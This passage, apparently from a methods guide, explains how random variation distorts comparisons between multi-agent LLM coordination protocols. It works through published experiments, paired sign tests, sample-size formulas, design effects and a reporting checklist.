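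Agents take many steps, so an early difference has more steps in which to affect the result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on 500 software repairs. For each combination, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, and the spread was no smaller at temperature 0. In one case, two runs at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens before one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

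Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well the agent performs. One model solved 31.4 per cent of the repairs at its recommended temperature and 20.4 per cent at 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance.

### How small differences grow when agents interact

In a team, one agent's accidental change becomes part of what the others read or act on. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, followed such changes through a committee of five agents that discussed health financing for 20 rounds. They first made the system fully repeatable, then nudged the model's internal activity at a moment when two tokens were nearly tied. The text stayed different in all 15 altered discussions that they followed to the end, and in three the committee reached a different decision. They chose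 these cases because the text had already changed, so 3 in 15 is not an estimate of how often a nudge changes the decision. They also didn't compare the committee with a single agent, which might be just as sensitive.

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) reworded a scenario without changing its meaning and found that committees often reached different decisions, even though exact reruns were identical. When the agents judged independently and only once, their decisions were usually less sensitive to the wording. Shortening the agents' memory of past arguments from 15 to 3 made the discussions diverge more slowly in all four scenarios tested.

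These committees only exchange text, but in a shared-state benchmark, differences can also spread through the environment, which may amplify or absorb them. If an agent uses up the last biological sample one step early, every later option changes. On the plain bridge, the score is the same whichever carrier goes first. Benchmark designers therefore have to measure the noise in each environment.

### Three arms that should have tied

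In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested whether agents do better when warned about earlier failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the service agent and the customer on 100 retail tasks, at temperature 0, with two attempts per task. After a failed attempt, the harness saved the last three tool calls in a store. The baseline arm ignored the store. The "pull" arm added a summary of the store to the agent's prompt before the next attempt, and the "intercept" arm added a warning whenever the agent repeated a saved call.

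On the first attempt the store is empty, so neither mechanism has anything to pass on and all three arms should do equally well. But the baseline solved 54 tasks, pull 62 and intercept 44. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then repeated the whole experiment on the same tasks. They call the two runs seeds, although the model's provider offers no way to set a seed. The table compares first attempts task by task.

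| Arms compared (X and Y) | Seed 1: only X / only Y / same result | Gap | Seed 2: only X / only Y / same result | Gap | Both seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and intercept | 21 / 11 / 68 | +10 | 13 / 13 / 74 | 0 | +5 |
| Pull and baseline | 18 / 10 / 72 | +8 | 15 / 18 / 67 | −3 | +2.5 |
| Pull and intercept | 27 / 9 / 64 | +18 | 18 / 21 / 61 | −3 | +7.5 |

On the second attempt with seed 1, when the warnings could have helped, all three arms solved exactly 54 tasks.

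To check that the arms were equivalent on the first attempt, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy read the code and audited the requests sent to the model. They used SHA-256, a function that turns text into a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one character does. For ten tasks, they compared four parts of the first request across the arms, and all 40 sets of fingerprints matched. The audit covers only opening requests, and none from the 100-task runs themselves. Later requests differ anyway, because the simulated customer words its messages differently each time. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy treat only the baseline and intercept arms as a clean comparison, because the pull arm's code still runs when the store is empty, although it returns the prompt unchanged.

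The paired sign test asks whether a gap could easily be luck. It ignores tasks on which both arms had the same result. If the arms are equally good, each remaining task is like a fair coin toss. With seed 1, the baseline and intercept arms disagreed on 32 tasks, and the baseline won 21 of them. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

*p* = 2 × [C(32, 21) + C(32, 22) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³² ≈ 0.11,

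where C(32, 21) is the number of ways to choose 21 tasks out of 32.

Comparing three pairs of arms gives three chances of a lucky result. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each *p* by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.33 here. The 18-point gap had a corrected *p* of 0.012, below the usual limit of 0.05, but it became −3 on the second seed. The correction must cover every comparison made, as the software package *evalci* (2026) does, not only those reported.

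Such corrections don't help if something affects a whole run. The sign test assumes that tasks are independent, but if the provider's servers behaved differently while one arm was running, the results on many of its tasks could change together. There is no evidence that this happened here, but it is still sensible to alternate between arms, task by task, so that any such disturbance affects them all.

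### Are published gains too small to trust?

With both seeds combined, the 95 per cent interval for the clean comparison runs from −2 to 12 points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compare this interval with ten published gains from coordination, taken from eight papers. Seven of the ten gains are below 12 points, including the 6-point advantage of direct messages over broadcasts for one model in Silo-Bench. Another is 13.5 points, and two are larger than 15. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy use the list to argue for measuring noise, not to judge the papers, which used different models, tasks and scores.

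The 12 points are not a fixed threshold, even for one benchmark, because the noise shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If the arms are equally good and disagree on 32 per cent of tasks, the gap will be within

± 1.96 × √(0.32/*N*)

about 95 per cent of the time, where *N* is the number of tasks. That is 11 points for 100 tasks and 3.5 for 1,000. A 6-point gain is therefore weak evidence from 100 tasks and good evidence from 1,000.

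Kaliyev and Maryanskyy state that their results come from one benchmark and mainly one model, and that the noise level doesn't carry over to other benchmarks or models. In tests with 30 tasks each, the first-attempt gaps were about zero for Haiku on airline-service tasks, and between 3 and 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on retail tasks. Not reusing their figure is wise, but these tests are too small to show that the noise level really differs, since the margin of error for 30 tasks is about 20 points. Their estimate that randomness in the provider's service contributes at most 3 points has the same problem, because it also comes from 30 tasks.

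The benchmark also involves little interaction through a shared state. The "peer" whose failures fill the store is an earlier attempt at the same task, and no two service agents work at the same time or compete for anything. Results might be more or less noisy when agents share a resource such as a knife or a budget.

### Controls with the mechanism switched off

The method is easier to apply to other protocols than the number is. For any protocol, an evaluator can add an arm that includes all of the protocol's code but prevents the mechanism from acting, for example by keeping the store empty or sending no messages through the channel. The gap between this arm and the plain baseline comes from chance and from accidental differences in the harness. A dummy channel serves a different purpose, because its agents do receive text.

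*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs a test of this kind on two samples from the same model and adds two safeguards. One is a positive control, a change known to have an effect. On the cargo bridge, telling each carrier what the other holds and who goes first in a tie should raise the score to 3.25. If the experiment can't detect that gain, its failure to find a difference between two protocols is weak evidence that none exists.

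The other is an equivalence bound, the largest difference the evaluator is willing to ignore, which the evaluator sets in advance. Two arms can be called equivalent within 5 points only if the whole interval for their difference lies between −5 and 5. The interval from −2 to 12 extends past 5, so even the two inactive arms haven't been shown to be equivalent by that standard.

### Success on the runs where the mechanism could act

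A mechanism that can act in only a few runs can hardly change an average over all of them. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy therefore define a second measure, coordination-active pass^*k*. Ordinary pass^*k* is the probability that *k* attempts at a task all succeed. The coordination-active version counts only tasks for which the store already held something when the attempt began. With two attempts per task, it measures success on the second attempt after the first one failed. Each comparison uses the tasks on which both arms failed the first time.

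| Arms compared (X and Y) | Tasks | Second attempt succeeded: X | Y | Only X / only Y / same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull and intercept | 29 | 28% | 28% | 5 / 5 / 19 |
| Pull and baseline | 28 | 14% | 29% | 2 / 6 / 20 |
| Intercept and baseline | 35 | 20% | 34% | 6 / 11 / 18 |

Warnings seem to have done more harm than good, but the counts are too small to tell. In the baseline column, agents with no warnings solved about a third of the tasks they had just failed, so a study without this baseline could easily have credited such recoveries to the warnings.

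This selection is fair because the arms are equivalent until the first failure, so the protocol can't influence which tasks qualify. The same reasoning works for longer episodes if the evaluator selects runs at the first moment the mechanism could act. The result then applies only to those runs, which are often harder.

The selection is biased if the protocol or the agents affect which runs qualify. Suppose that a message channel has no effect at all, and that agents solve 80 per cent of 50 easy tasks and 20 per cent of 50 hard ones. They send messages on all the hard tasks but on only 10 of the easy ones. Their success rate on runs with messages is

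(10 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2) / 60 = 30 per cent,

compared with 50 per cent for a baseline on all 100 tasks. The useless channel appears to cost 20 points.

Comparing the same 60 tasks in both arms would fix this example, but not one in which agents ask for help after an unlucky start. A better design is to let every run continue until an agent first tries to send a message, then randomly enable or disable the channel for the rest of the run. Both groups then consist of runs in which an agent tried to communicate, so the difference between them is due to the channel.

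Someone deciding whether to install the system still needs the success rate over all runs, because a mechanism that helps greatly in one task out of a hundred may not be worth using.

### How many tasks are enough

For each task, let *D* be 1 if only the first arm succeeds, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The average of *D* is the gap between the arms, δ. If the arms disagree on a share *d* of the tasks, the variance of *D* is *d* − δ², which is close to *d* when the gap is small. The number of paired tasks needed is then roughly

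*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / δ².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent level. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it detects a real gap of size δ four times out of five. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a general version of this formula that also covers graded scores.

In the first-seed comparison of the baseline and intercept arms, 32 of 100 pairs disagreed, so *d* = 0.32. To detect a 10-point gap,

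*N* = 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.10² ≈ 250.

For a 5-point gap, *N* = 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.05² ≈ 1,000. Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy use a slightly more exact formula and get 249 pairs for a 10-point gap and 1,003 for a 5-point gap. If the two arms ran on different tasks, each arm would need 388 tasks for the 10-point gap and 1,565 for the 5-point gap. With a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, the 1.96 becomes 2.39 and the 10-point gap needs about 335 pairs. Without the correction, 100 pairs can reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more.

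The retail benchmark has 114 tasks, so 250 pairs would require running each task more than twice. Whether repeats are as good as new tasks depends on the source of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from a model's varying answers to the same question from the noise due to which questions are in the test. With *K* runs of each task in each arm, the variance of the measured gap is

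(1/*N*) × (*V*ₜₐₛₖ + *V*ᵣᵤₙ/*K*),

where *V*ₜₐₛₖ is how much the true gap varies from task to task and *V*ᵣᵤₙ is the variation between runs of the same task. Suppose the 0.32 consists of 0.08 for tasks and 0.24 for runs. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5.7 points for one run per task and 3.7 points for four, but it can never fall below 2.8 without more tasks.

Wang finds that variation between runs is usually the larger part of the noise in paired comparisons of language models, so repeating runs is often worthwhile. On a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to be told apart without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated runs. Matching the environment's random events across arms, as described earlier, also helps by lowering *d*.

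A benchmark with only a few scenarios relies heavily on repeated runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of coding agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. A typical combination's results varied more from run to run than the six averages differed from each other. In comparisons based on three runs, the weaker combination came out ahead between 28 and 44 per cent of the time. Telling the combinations apart reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

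### What counts as one observation

All these formulas assume independent observations. Agents that share an episode affect one another and meet the same events, so the independent observation is the episode. Counting each agent or step as a separate observation makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

A deadlock among five philosophers happens to all of them at once, so each episode should count as one observation. In the DPBench conditions with no deadlocks in 20 episodes, the 95 per cent interval for the deadlock rate extends to 16 per cent. Counting the 100 philosophers separately would wrongly lower that limit to 4 per cent, and counting all 600 steps would lower it even further.

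Agents that share an episode are often only partly alike. If each episode has *m* agents and the correlation between their results is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent agents by a factor called the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

For the deadlocked philosophers, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 5, so five agents count as one. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) reports estimates of ρ from slightly below zero to 0.129 for groups of eight copies of one model. The highest estimate gives a design effect of 1.91, so 64 agents in eight groups would count as about 34 independent ones.

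Their main result is that after 30 rounds of conversation, agents' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had changed more than those of agents that never talked. This doesn't by itself show that agents in a group are correlated, since each could have changed independently. Agents that spent the same effort writing alone also showed about three-quarters of the extra change. But Zheng and colleagues are right to treat each group as one observation, because we can't assume that agents that read each other's messages are independent, even if the estimated correlation is small.

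The simplest analysis reduces each episode to one number and compares those numbers between arms. This makes it obvious when there are too few episodes. With three episodes per arm, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, so a two-sided test that compares the actual division with all the others can't give a *p* below 0.10, however large the difference between the arms.

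Episodes can also depend on each other. If agents keep their memories from one episode to the next, the whole sequence is one observation. Episodes may share a random seed. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) warns that its 36 combinations of model, topic and seed are not independent replications because some share a seed. Tasks built from one template may all favour the same protocol. Kotawala found that 4 of 9 neighbouring pairs on a leaderboard were too close to separate reliably, and that the number rose to 6 after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject.

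### What to report

A report on a comparison between protocols should include at least the following:

- what counts as one independent observation, and how many there are in each arm, with the numbers of tasks and repeats listed separately
- the model version, temperature and harness, and whether the arms ran alternately or one after the other
- for each pair of arms, how many tasks only one of them solved and how many had the same result, with the gap and its 95 per cent interval
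- the gap between arms with the mechanism switched off, from at least two repetitions, and how the evaluator checked that the arms were equivalent
- every comparison made, including those that showed nothing, and the correction applied
- success on all runs and on the runs where the mechanism could act, with the rule for selecting them and their number
- the smallest gap that the experiment could detect with 80 per cent power, calculated before the main runs
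- the number of failed or excluded runs in each arm, and the reasons
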